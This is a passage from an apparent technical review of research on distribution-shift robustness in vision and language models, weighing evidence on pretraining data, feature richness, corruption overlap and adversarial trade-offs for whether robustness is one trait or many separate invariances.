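Many teams pretrain on one dataset and then fine-tune on their own. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied which properties of the first dataset make the fine-tuned network more robust. They fine-tuned networks on iWildCam, a set of about 130,000 photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras in the wild, and tested them on photographs from other cameras. Pretrained networks lie on a higher trend line than networks trained on iWildCam alone.

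The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, made the networks clearly more robust than no pretraining, but pretraining on 5,000 did not. Finer labels also helped. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 232 reduced robustness slightly and merging them into 17 reduced it more, but even five broad categories were better than no pretraining.

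The diversity of the pretraining data hardly affected robustness. At a fixed total of 60,000 images, it made no difference whether the team used more categories or more images per category. The number of narrower categories within each broad one (four, eight or twelve) didn't matter either. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were as robust as networks pretrained only on its animals, even though the later task consisted entirely of animals. Even pretraining on artificial fractal patterns gave some benefit.

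The apparent conflict with Fang and colleagues, who ruled out size and credited diversity, may come from the different settings in which the two teams varied size. Fang and colleagues' argument concerns models trained on different amounts of data from the same distribution. In Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments, the pretraining set has to teach features that survive a second round of training, and a very small set may not teach enough of them.

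Pretraining on pictures of furniture and tools helps a network recognize animals on an unfamiliar camera, and overlap between the pretraining images and the test set is unlikely to explain this. The result is some of the better evidence that pretraining supplies something general. But the experiments cover mainly one shift, and pretraining did not help on all the others. On fMoW, a satellite image dataset, pretrained and untrained networks followed the same line, and in DomainNet pretraining changed the line only for some pairs of styles.

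CLIP models, including OpenAI's with 400 million training pairs, also lay on the same iWildCam line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP's large advantage on sketches did not come with extra robustness to new cameras. Fine-tuning can erode robustness, so CLIP may have had an advantage on new cameras and lost it during fine-tuning.

### Near copies and whole styles

CLIP may do well on sketches simply because its training data contain many of them. On this coverage explanation, a web collection is so large that it includes the kinds of images in the shifted test sets, so those sets are no longer out of distribution.

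In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first checked for near duplicates. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a near duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

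The team then started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet, deleted every image that resembled a test sketch more than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet did, and trained CLIP again. This removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained model with similar ImageNet accuracy would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches right, so near copies explain little of CLIP's advantage.

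Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) found that this experiment's training set still contained at least 11 million renditions (drawings, paintings and other stylized pictures) even after pruning. To remove the whole style, they labeled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and kept only images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. Each figure in the table is an average over several test sets.

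| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Compared with training on the random sample, training without renditions lowered accuracy by 18.7 points on renditions and 0.7 points on photographs. On ObjectNet and the other shifted photograph sets, the photographs-only models had as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION samples, so the loss was specific to renditions. On most rendition test sets, after the team had removed stray photographs, the photographs-only models were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on the same number of random LAION images. This ratio held for training sets from 4 million to 57 million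 images.

The separate-invariances view predicts this pattern, since on that view training on drawings makes a model robust to drawings and little else. The pattern is hard to explain if robustness is one general trait, because the models trained only on photographs should then have kept or lost their robustness on all the tests together.

Coverage does not explain everything. A model trained only on photographs still recognized 22% of the renditions, far above chance, although a few renditions may have been in its training set. Models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. Knowing what cows look like in photographs evidently helps a model learn to recognize drawn cows, though this benefit could come from knowledge of cows rather than tolerance of changes in style.

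The two studies are compatible if CLIP learns about drawings in general. The 2023 study suggests that CLIP may combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize sketched dogs. It would then have a real invariance to drawing style that extends to objects it has never seen drawn but depends on having seen drawings of other objects.

Coverage also matters for individual categories. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often a concept appears in four image-text collections with how well models handle it on test sets that include 17 for classification. It concludes that performance depends on this frequency and that steady gains require exponentially more examples.

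### New distortions and new combinations

The coverage explanation implies that web-trained models should struggle with changes that are absent from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to test this. They easily found LAION images with the noise, blur, weather effects and compression used in the standard corruption benchmark, so they invented six stranger distortions. One replaces the tiles of an image with small pictures of similar color, and another replaces the whole image with bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while the older benchmark is about 40 from it.

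Li and colleagues tested 58 image classifiers, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 16 broad categories. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on the old corruptions but was much lower on the new ones, where the models also differed far more from one another. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. Some networks can therefore cope with distortions that were almost certainly absent from their training data, which coverage alone cannot explain. Li and colleagues report each model's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on all six distortions, so an analyst could check whether the same models lead on every distortion once ImageNet accuracy is held fixed.

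*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test for specialized uses. A language model proposed realistic corruptions for each of six domains, and the CLIP-like models tested varied substantially in robustness.

Several recent experiments separate the variety of training data from its quantity, which Fang and colleagues did not do. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that vision models needed to see enough different combinations of familiar concepts to recognize new ones, and that more training images alone were not enough. Large pretrained models had only part of this ability.

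*DIVE* (2026) reports the same contrast for language-model agents that use software tools. With 12,000 training examples, using tools from four domains instead of one improved results on unfamiliar benchmarks. Increasing the examples to 48,000 with the same tools mainly improved familiar routines and could widen the gap on most of the unfamiliar benchmarks.

In robotics, *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) found that more training environments and more altered versions of each scene improved robustness to camera angle, lighting and distracting objects. With 10 altered versions of each scene, the success rate under changed camera angles rose from 27% with 100 environments to 43% with 10,000. The researchers think that robustness to camera angle may need more varied data than robustness to lighting or distracting objects. The same changes to the data improved all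 three kinds of robustness, but possibly in different ways and at different rates.

### What more data does not fix

Background shifts are harder to reconcile with the idea that pretraining data raise every robustness score. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) distinguishes failures to extrapolate beyond the fine-tuning data from failures caused by bias in that data. In its tests on synthetic and natural shifts, pretraining helped with extrapolation but not with bias.

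The animal classifier shows why this is plausible. If nearly all the fine-tuning photographs were taken by day, they contain little information about night scenes, but pretraining can supply it. If nearly all the cows stand on grass, however, relying on grass improves accuracy on the fine-tuning data, whatever the network learned in pretraining. Methods that remove the bias address this second problem, so they complement pretraining.

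CLIP models have the same weakness without any fine-tuning. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against water or land. CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. A model trained on 12 million image-text pairs was less sensitive to the background than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. The smaller-data model also used a different training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

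The CounterAnimal benchmark tests CLIP models on animals in their usual surroundings and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. According to *SwordBench* (2026), accuracy drops significantly in the unusual surroundings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) cautions that reliance on backgrounds cannot explain the whole drop.

### One cause without one trait

Scaling runs cannot show whether robustness is one trait or several invariances, because a larger random sample contains more of every kind of image. By the 2024 study's estimates, renditions make up 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION, so a random sample of 4 million images contains roughly 300,000 to 550,000 of them, and one of 57 million contains 4.5 to 7.9 million. The numbers of blurred photographs and objects at odd angles increase by the same factor. A network that learned a separate tolerance from each kind of image would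 improve on every test, just as Djolonga and colleagues' networks did.

The same arithmetic may explain why backgrounds are different. A sample fourteen times larger contains fourteen times as many cows on beaches and fourteen times as many on grass, so grass predicts cows as well as before.

Changing the pretraining data is a sharper test, and the results so far favor separate invariances. The best web source of training data differs from shift to shift, and removing renditions mainly lowers scores on rendition tests. A stronger experiment would remove one kind of image at a time, such as drawings, blurred photographs or unusual angles, train a new model each time, and compare the drops in score across all the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have done this only for renditions. They expect other kinds of image to behave the same way, but note that many are harder to define and that sorting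 them takes a lot of manual work.

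## Experiments on the features that models learn

Varied pretraining data may make networks robust by teaching them more features. A feature is any property of an image that a network computes, such as the outline of a cow, the texture of its fur or the green of the pasture behind it. According to the feature-richness hypothesis, a network that has learned many features of an object can rely on the rest when a shift disables some, as blur disables the texture of fur.

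Suppose that each feature has a 0.5 probability of surviving a shift, independently of the others. A classifier with one useful feature would still have a working feature after 50% of shifts, a classifier with three after 87.5%, and a classifier with six after 98%. The number of features would then act like a general trait, because having more of them would raise robustness to every shift, even though each feature helps with only some shifts. This calculation assumes that the classifier relies on whichever features survive, which real classifiers often don't do.

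### Features that are present but unused

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether networks that rely on a spurious attribute fail to learn better features or learn them but give them too little weight. They trained networks in the ordinary way, then kept the features fixed and trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious attribute no longer predicted the label.

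The experiment measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious attribute it handles worst. In Waterbirds, the two rare combinations of bird and background had 184 and 56 training images, compared with 3,498 and 1,057 for the two common ones.

| Dataset and spurious attribute | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
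|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, hair color (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, contradiction between sentences (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The useful features were therefore present all along. Average accuracy fell because the spurious attribute does help on the common combinations.

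Networks can learn useful features even when they perform badly after a distribution shift. Networks trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land had 38.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the birds were shown on plain gray. These networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied the bird features, but small networks without pretraining behaved similarly. They were trained on images with an easy digit on top and a harder object below. Even networks with 0% worst-group accuracy often had features from which a new last layer could identify the lower object. The main exception was when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the lower object was a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. A network may never learn a useful feature well if an easier one is enough to predict the training labels.

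Even with the same features, a weighting that suits one shift can be wrong for another. Suppose the animal classifier has an outline feature and a pasture feature, and answers "cow" if their weighted sum is positive. For a cow on a beach, the outline gives +1 and the missing pasture gives −1. If the outline has weight 1 and the pasture weight 2, the sum is −1 and the classifier is wrong. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and it is right. Now suppose heavy blur distorts the outline of a cow in a field, so that the outline gives −0.5 and the pasture +1. The first weighting gives 1.5, which is right, and the second gives −0.5, which is wrong.

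Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Retraining the last layer on pictures with random backgrounds improved accuracy on objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. It brought only a small gain on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, and only with all 45,000 retraining images. Retraining on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures without their natural texture raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R more, from 23.8% to 27.2%, and its accuracy on corrupted images by about one point. The same retraining helped a vision transformer on corrupted images but not on ImageNet-R. A network can thus hold features useful for many shifts but need a different selection of them for each shift.

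In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

Some useful features may also disappear before the last layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this by training new classifiers on the output of earlier layers, using only the original training data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% with the usual features and 82.0% with those of the best earlier layer. The gains were 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and less than half a point on ImageNet-R. On the three datasets with rare groups, the layer just before the usual one always did better, which suggests a general pattern in where networks lose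 information. But the best layer varied with the dataset and the shift, and Uselis and Oh needed some shifted images to choose it.

### Collecting more features

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, define precisely what it means for one set of features to be richer than another. For a set of features Φ and a data distribution P, let

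C*_P(Φ) = min_w E_P[ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)],

which is the lowest average loss ℓ that any weighted sum of the features can reach. A set Φ₁ contains information missing from Φ₂ if adding it lowers the loss, that is, if C*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C*_P(Φ₂). Because the loss depends on P, two sets can be equivalent on photographs and very different on sketches.

Ordinary training does not push a network to keep a feature that doesn't further improve its performance on the training data. Zhang and Bottou therefore expected networks trained with different random seeds to end up with different features. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, concatenated their features, and trained a new last layer for each of three other image datasets.

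| Features from | ImageNet | iNaturalist (species) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One network four times as wide | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Ten ResNet-50s with different seeds | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

The wide network and the ten combined networks are equally accurate on ImageNet, so general accuracy cannot explain the gap between them on the other three datasets. The result also suggests why D'Amour and colleagues' copies of one network did well on different corruptions. Each copy may have kept a different selection of features.

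Networks seem to find many of these features and then drop them. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots during a single training run and combined their features. The combination worked about as well as five separately trained networks for learning new categories from a few examples.

iNaturalist and the CIFAR datasets have their own categories, so success on them shows that features transfer to new tasks, which is easier to arrange than robustness because the new last layer learns from the new pictures. The tumor images of Camelyon17 are a closer test. With features from 20 networks instead of one, average accuracy on an unfamiliar hospital rose from 66.6% to 76.5%, and the standard deviation across five runs fell from 9.8 points to 0.5. Part of that gain may come from averaging out the luck of individual seeds.

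### Robustness during fine-tuning

A network's robustness can change during fine-tuning even though its training data stay the same. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured the effective robustness of pretrained networks after every epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. It rose, peaked partway through and then fell. During the fall, accuracy on the shifted images kept rising, but by less than the gain in ID accuracy would predict. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

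Andreassen and colleagues tested whether networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on its original task from 69% to 39%. Mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

Changes in the last layer alone can produce the effect. Effective robustness followed much the same course when the team trained only the last layer and kept the features fixed. Similarly, CLIP had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when its last layer was built from text descriptions of the categories, and none when its last layer was trained on ImageNet. The image features were identical, so the difference must come from how the last layer weighted them.

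Freezing the features does not protect robustness and can reduce it. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on six kinds of images. Training only the last layer gave the lowest average out-of-distribution robustness, 61%, and fine-tuning the whole network gave the highest, 73%.

If a single trait produced effective robustness on every shift, effective robustness should fade on all of them together. Andreassen and colleagues tracked one large network on three shifted datasets. By the end of training, its effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2 but not on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R. This is only modest evidence for separate invariances, because models differ little in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

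*Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) trained a model on varied data to reconstruct images from fast scans, then fine-tuned it on one new dataset at a time. Each time, the model improved on that dataset and got worse on all the others. Fine-tuning may have weakened a general trait or many separate skills that the new dataset did not exercise.

Networks with high effective robustness also correctly classify some images that other models get wrong. All the ordinary models in Andreassen and colleagues' comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. A network pretrained on JFT got 10% of these right (237 images), and CLIP got about 8%. Mania and Sra's explanation of the accuracy line assumes that the same images are hard for different models, which is not true of these networks. Extra features are a plausible reason, but it is unclear from the 237 images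 which ones, since the images belonged to 198 categories and the team found no pattern among them.

### Measuring richness apart from robustness

Researchers often infer from a model's robustness that it has rich features, then cite those features to explain the robustness. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* about accuracy, which often serves as a stand-in for richness. Zhang and Bottou's definition is also circular if researchers apply it to the shifted data, because features that are richer for sketches are, by definition, features that allow better classification of sketches. Richness can explain a model's score on sketches only if researchers measure it some other way and then predict the score from it.

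In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that a network's features encode. Robust CLIP models encoded many, but so did the non-robust CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on captioned ImageNet pictures. The number of concepts therefore did not predict robustness, and the team suspects that the high number comes from training on language.

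Robustness did correlate with the presence of outlier features, whose activations are far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues detected them by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized activations, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis was far above 3 in most of the robust CLIP models and about 3 in the non-robust ones, and it fell with fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models kept some of their robustness after the outliers disappeared. The hypothesis also predicts many useful features, not a few extreme ones. The outliers may simply result from pretraining on web data, which all the robust models shared.

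"Rich" also has a second meaning, nearly opposite to the first. In theoretical work, a network trains in the rich regime if it changes its features to fit the task, and in the lazy regime if it mostly adjusts the weights on features it already has. Rich training in this sense tends to leave a network with few features, about as many as there are categories. Nam and colleagues measure how rich training is in this sense by comparing the activations before and after the last layer, without using labels or accuracy.

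Their example shows how such training can hurt. They encoded the correct answer in the first ten pixels of images of handwritten digits during training and put random answers there at test time. The fully trained network relied on those ten pixels and did badly. A network with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, links the two meanings. Nam and colleagues found that more weight decay pushed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 further into the rich regime and raised its accuracy from 93.5% to 94.8%. In Zhang and Bottou's experiments, weight decay left a ResNet-18 with a smaller set of features. It raised the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but cut its accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

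Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, varied how strongly training reshapes a network's features. As they increased this reshaping, accuracy kept improving on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, with a new last layer, rose at first and then dropped sharply. The same change to training therefore helped with corruption but eventually hurt with new categories. Their measure of richness is roughly the number of categories that a network can separate per dimension of its features. It followed the CIFAR-100 accuracy closely, which is not surprising because it also measures how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories.

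Two other recent studies measure or change richness without starting from robustness scores:

- *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) changed the training algorithm. Networks trained with Adam learned richer features than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which favored simple solutions. The Adam networks were more robust to spurious attributes and to some shifts. A change of algorithm may alter more than richness, however.
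- *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) used only ID images to describe the geometry of a network's features, including how strongly the graph that links neighboring images curves. Across checkpoints of a ResNet-18, higher curvature went with higher accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 sets. ID accuracy also changes during training, so the correlation may partly reflect general accuracy.

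### Perturbations inside language models

If one trait protects a model against many shifts, we might expect those shifts to disturb the same parts of the model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 passages of text in six ways and traced the effects through four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. These are small, older models, which makes such tracing practical.

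Chan and colleagues examined the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. Some heads attend to the previous token, duplicate heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and induction heads attend to whatever followed that earlier occurrence. The last three columns of the table give the rank correlation between how strongly a head plays each role and how much more widely its attention spreads when 30% of the text changes. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that changes.

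| Perturbation | Output divergence | Previous-token role | Duplicate role | Induction role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | −0.47 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | −0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | −0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

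All six perturbations spread out the attention of induction heads. They spread the attention of previous-token heads less, or even narrowed it. Random characters and typos had almost the same pattern of effects, as did random tokens and random words. Duplicate heads responded strongly to shuffling but hardly at all to misspelling.

The perturbations' effects on internal representations differ in a similar way. Random characters and typos changed the representations most, while shuffling changed them comparatively little. Random characters and typos also reduced the number of dimensions along which early-layer activations vary, whereas random tokens increased it more than any other perturbation. However, misspelling changes how the model splits text into tokens, so some of the apparent change comes from comparing different tokens at the same position.

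The correlations also don't show whether different perturbations affect the same individual heads. Two perturbations could both affect induction heads as a group but disturb different ones most. Directly comparing the 144 changes in attention between perturbations would settle this.

Chan and colleagues could intervene on individual attention heads for random tokens and shuffling, because both keep the number of tokens the same. They ran the model on altered text, replaced one head's output with its output on the clean text, and measured how much of the model's performance returned. Copying heads, which promote the tokens they attend to, tended to restore the most under both perturbations. The rank correlation between how strongly a head copies and how well it restores the model's predictions was 0.73 for random tokens and about 0.5 for shuffling, after adjustment for the head's layer and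 the size of its weights. This is the study's best evidence for a shared mechanism, although Chan and colleagues note that these heads may simply have a large influence on everything.

Whether GPT-2 or Qwen2.5 models were more robust depended on the perturbation and the measure. When 30% of the text was changed, GPT-2 models lost less predictive accuracy than Qwen2.5 models under five of the six perturbations, but more under shuffling. Measured by output divergence, GPT-2 models did slightly worse under all six. The reversal under shuffling is consistent with robustness being a set of separate invariances, but the two families tokenize text differently, which makes their prediction scores hard to compare.

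## Experiments that train for one shift and test on others

If robustness to distribution shift is one general trait, training a network on one shift should also make it more robust to others. Image corruptions are convenient for testing this because experimenters can blur or darken as many training and test images as they want.

### The overlapping score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure how far training against one corruption helps with another. For corruptions A and B, they train three copies of a network. One sees only clean images, one sees images half of which have corruption A, and one sees images half of which have corruption B. A copy's robustness to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlapping score is

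O = max{0, ½ · [(R_B(a) − R_B(0)) / (R_B(b) − R_B(0)) + (R_A(b) − R_A(0)) / (R_A(a) − R_A(0))]},

where R_B(a) is the robustness to B of the copy trained on A, R_B(b) that of the copy trained on B itself, and R_B(0) that of the clean copy. Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption as a share of the gain from direct training.

Suppose the clean copy has a robustness of 0.50 to blur and 0.40 to noise. Training on blur raises its robustness to 0.90 on blur and 0.50 on noise, while training on noise raises it to 0.70 on blur and 0.80 on noise. Blur training then gives 0.10/0.40, or 25%, of the noise gain from training on noise itself, and noise training gives 0.20/0.40, or 50%, of the blur gain from training on blur itself. The score is the average, 0.375. Because the formula averages the two directions and never goes below zero, it can't show that training helps in only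 one direction, or that training on one corruption reduces robustness to another.

The team computed the score for the 15 corruptions in the standard ImageNet benchmark, using 100 of ImageNet's categories, and got similar results with two network designs. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture, overlapped considerably. The team also looked for corruptions that overlapped with none of the 15 and found two. One covers the edges of the picture with a plain border, and the other hides a square patch.

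They then tested four networks that other researchers had made robust to the standard corruptions. Three made more errors than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both the border and the patch. The fourth, trained with AugMix, which blends several random transformations of each picture, did slightly better than the ordinary network on the border and equally well on the patch. So the scores had correctly indicated where robustness would fail to carry over, even in networks trained in quite different ways.

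The same researchers extended the method to 40 corruptions in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), sorting them into six groups by their patterns of overlap. Five groups are easy to interpret as spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts and color distortions. The sixth is mixed. To check the groups, they measured how much accuracy 21 other classifiers, with varied designs and training, lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for two in different groups.

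This favors separate invariances, where one invariance means tolerance of blur in general rather than of each type of blur. The groups came from one set of networks and the correlations from another, so the check is not circular. The number of groups, six, is less meaningful, because the team kept adding groups until the average correlation within them passed 0.5, and they expect that a longer list of corruptions would break up the mixed group. The 0.10 is an average over hundreds of pairs, so it may hide some positive and some negative correlations.

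Laugros and colleagues also asked which corruptions best predict robustness to natural shifts such as sketches and unusual poses. They built thousands of random benchmarks from their 40 corruptions. For benchmarks of six corruptions from only two groups, the average correlation with robustness on five natural test sets was 0.67. It rose to 0.69 with three groups and 0.72 with all six. Benchmarks of 18 corruptions from all six groups reached 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the standard benchmark, but the standard benchmark better predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.86 against 0.79).

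If new photographs differ from old ones in background, resolution and viewpoint at once, and each difference requires its own invariance, a broader benchmark should better predict robustness to the new photographs. The same result should follow if robustness is a single ability, because a more varied test also measures a single ability better.

### Noise, fog and image frequency

The general-trait view is weakest where training on one corruption barely helps with a very similar one. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories, each copy on images with a single distortion. Each copy far outperformed human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance (about 6%)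 on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Training on many distortions did not make networks robust to a type of noise they had not seen. The team trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight distortions in its training, but accuracy on the missing noise was 11% to 14%. A network trained directly on that noise scored above 70%.

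This seems to conflict with the large overlap between noises in the standard benchmark. Noise strength may explain the difference, since Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested with salt-and-pepper noise that replaced up to 95% of the pixels. If so, two types of noise can share an invariance when mild but need different ones when severe.

Training against one corruption can also reduce accuracy on another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over five corruption strengths.

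| Training | Impulse noise | Pixelation | Contrast | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% | 73% | 82% | 90% | 77% |
| With added Gaussian noise | 83% | 90% | 57% | 72% | 83% |
| Against adversarial examples | 69% | 85% | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| With AutoAugment, a varied mixture of transformations | 86% | 71% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Noise training raised the average by about 6 points but lowered scores by 25 points on low-contrast pictures and 18 on fog. A single trait that raises every robustness score could not produce changes in opposite directions.

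Yin and colleagues explain these results by image frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad variations in brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. Noise is richer in high frequencies than natural images are, whereas fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low ones. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern, which fog distorts.

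They tested the explanation by adding noise of a fixed total size in chosen frequency bands. With noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained on noise or adversarial examples. At high frequencies, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one. Removing high frequencies from every picture before it reached the network had effects similar to those of noise training, raising accuracy from 73% to 89% on Gaussian blur and lowering it from 90% to 82% on fog.

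However, two changes can match in their frequency statistics and still require different invariances. The team made a "fog noise" with the same strength at each frequency as real fog effects, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise but worse on fog, with accuracy on the thickest fog falling from 74% to 46%.

### A proven trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in some settings no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature of the input by a small amount. An ℓ1 attack has a limit on the total change across all features, but it can put all of that change into a single feature.

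In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals y most of the time. There are also many weak features, each equal to ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small. An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature.

Under the ℓ∞ attack, a positive example's strong feature is usually still +1, but its weak features now lean negative. Under the ℓ1 attack, the attacker has flipped the strong feature of a negative example, so it is usually +1, and the weak features still lean negative. These two groups have identical distributions. Any answer a classifier gives on such inputs is right for one group and wrong for the other, so its error rates on the two groups add up to 100%. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the average error over the two attacks is at least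 50%, no better than chance.

For example, suppose there are 900 weak features with η = 0.1, and the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A classifier that sums the weak features is 99.9% accurate on unaltered data and 99.8% accurate under the ℓ1 attack, but only 0.1% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still 95% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack, but 0% accurate under the ℓ1 attack.

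Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs in real networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network trained against several attacks was as robust to each one as a network trained against that attack alone.

The proof rules out a general trait that protects against every perturbation, but it provides little evidence about shifts such as fog or sketches. It assumes an attacker who picks the worst change for each example, and weather isn't chosen that way. The setting also contains no feature that survives both attacks. A classifier could avoid the trade-off by relying on such a feature, much as the feature-richness hypothesis suggests.

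### Natural shifts and shortcuts

With natural shifts, experimenters usually compare training methods, since they can't generate the new data at will. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested several methods on new datasets that included paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, blurry photographs, and pictures of storefronts from different countries, years and cameras. Some methods consistently helped when the texture or local detail of the images changed but not when the country changed, and no method helped on every shift.

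Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, divide shifts into two kinds. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets, and correlation shift from features that occur in both but predict the label differently. The two are close to what Wiles and colleagues call unseen data shift and spurious correlation. If p and q are the training and test distributions and z is a feature that does not determine the label, the amounts are

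D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz and D_cor ∝ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz,

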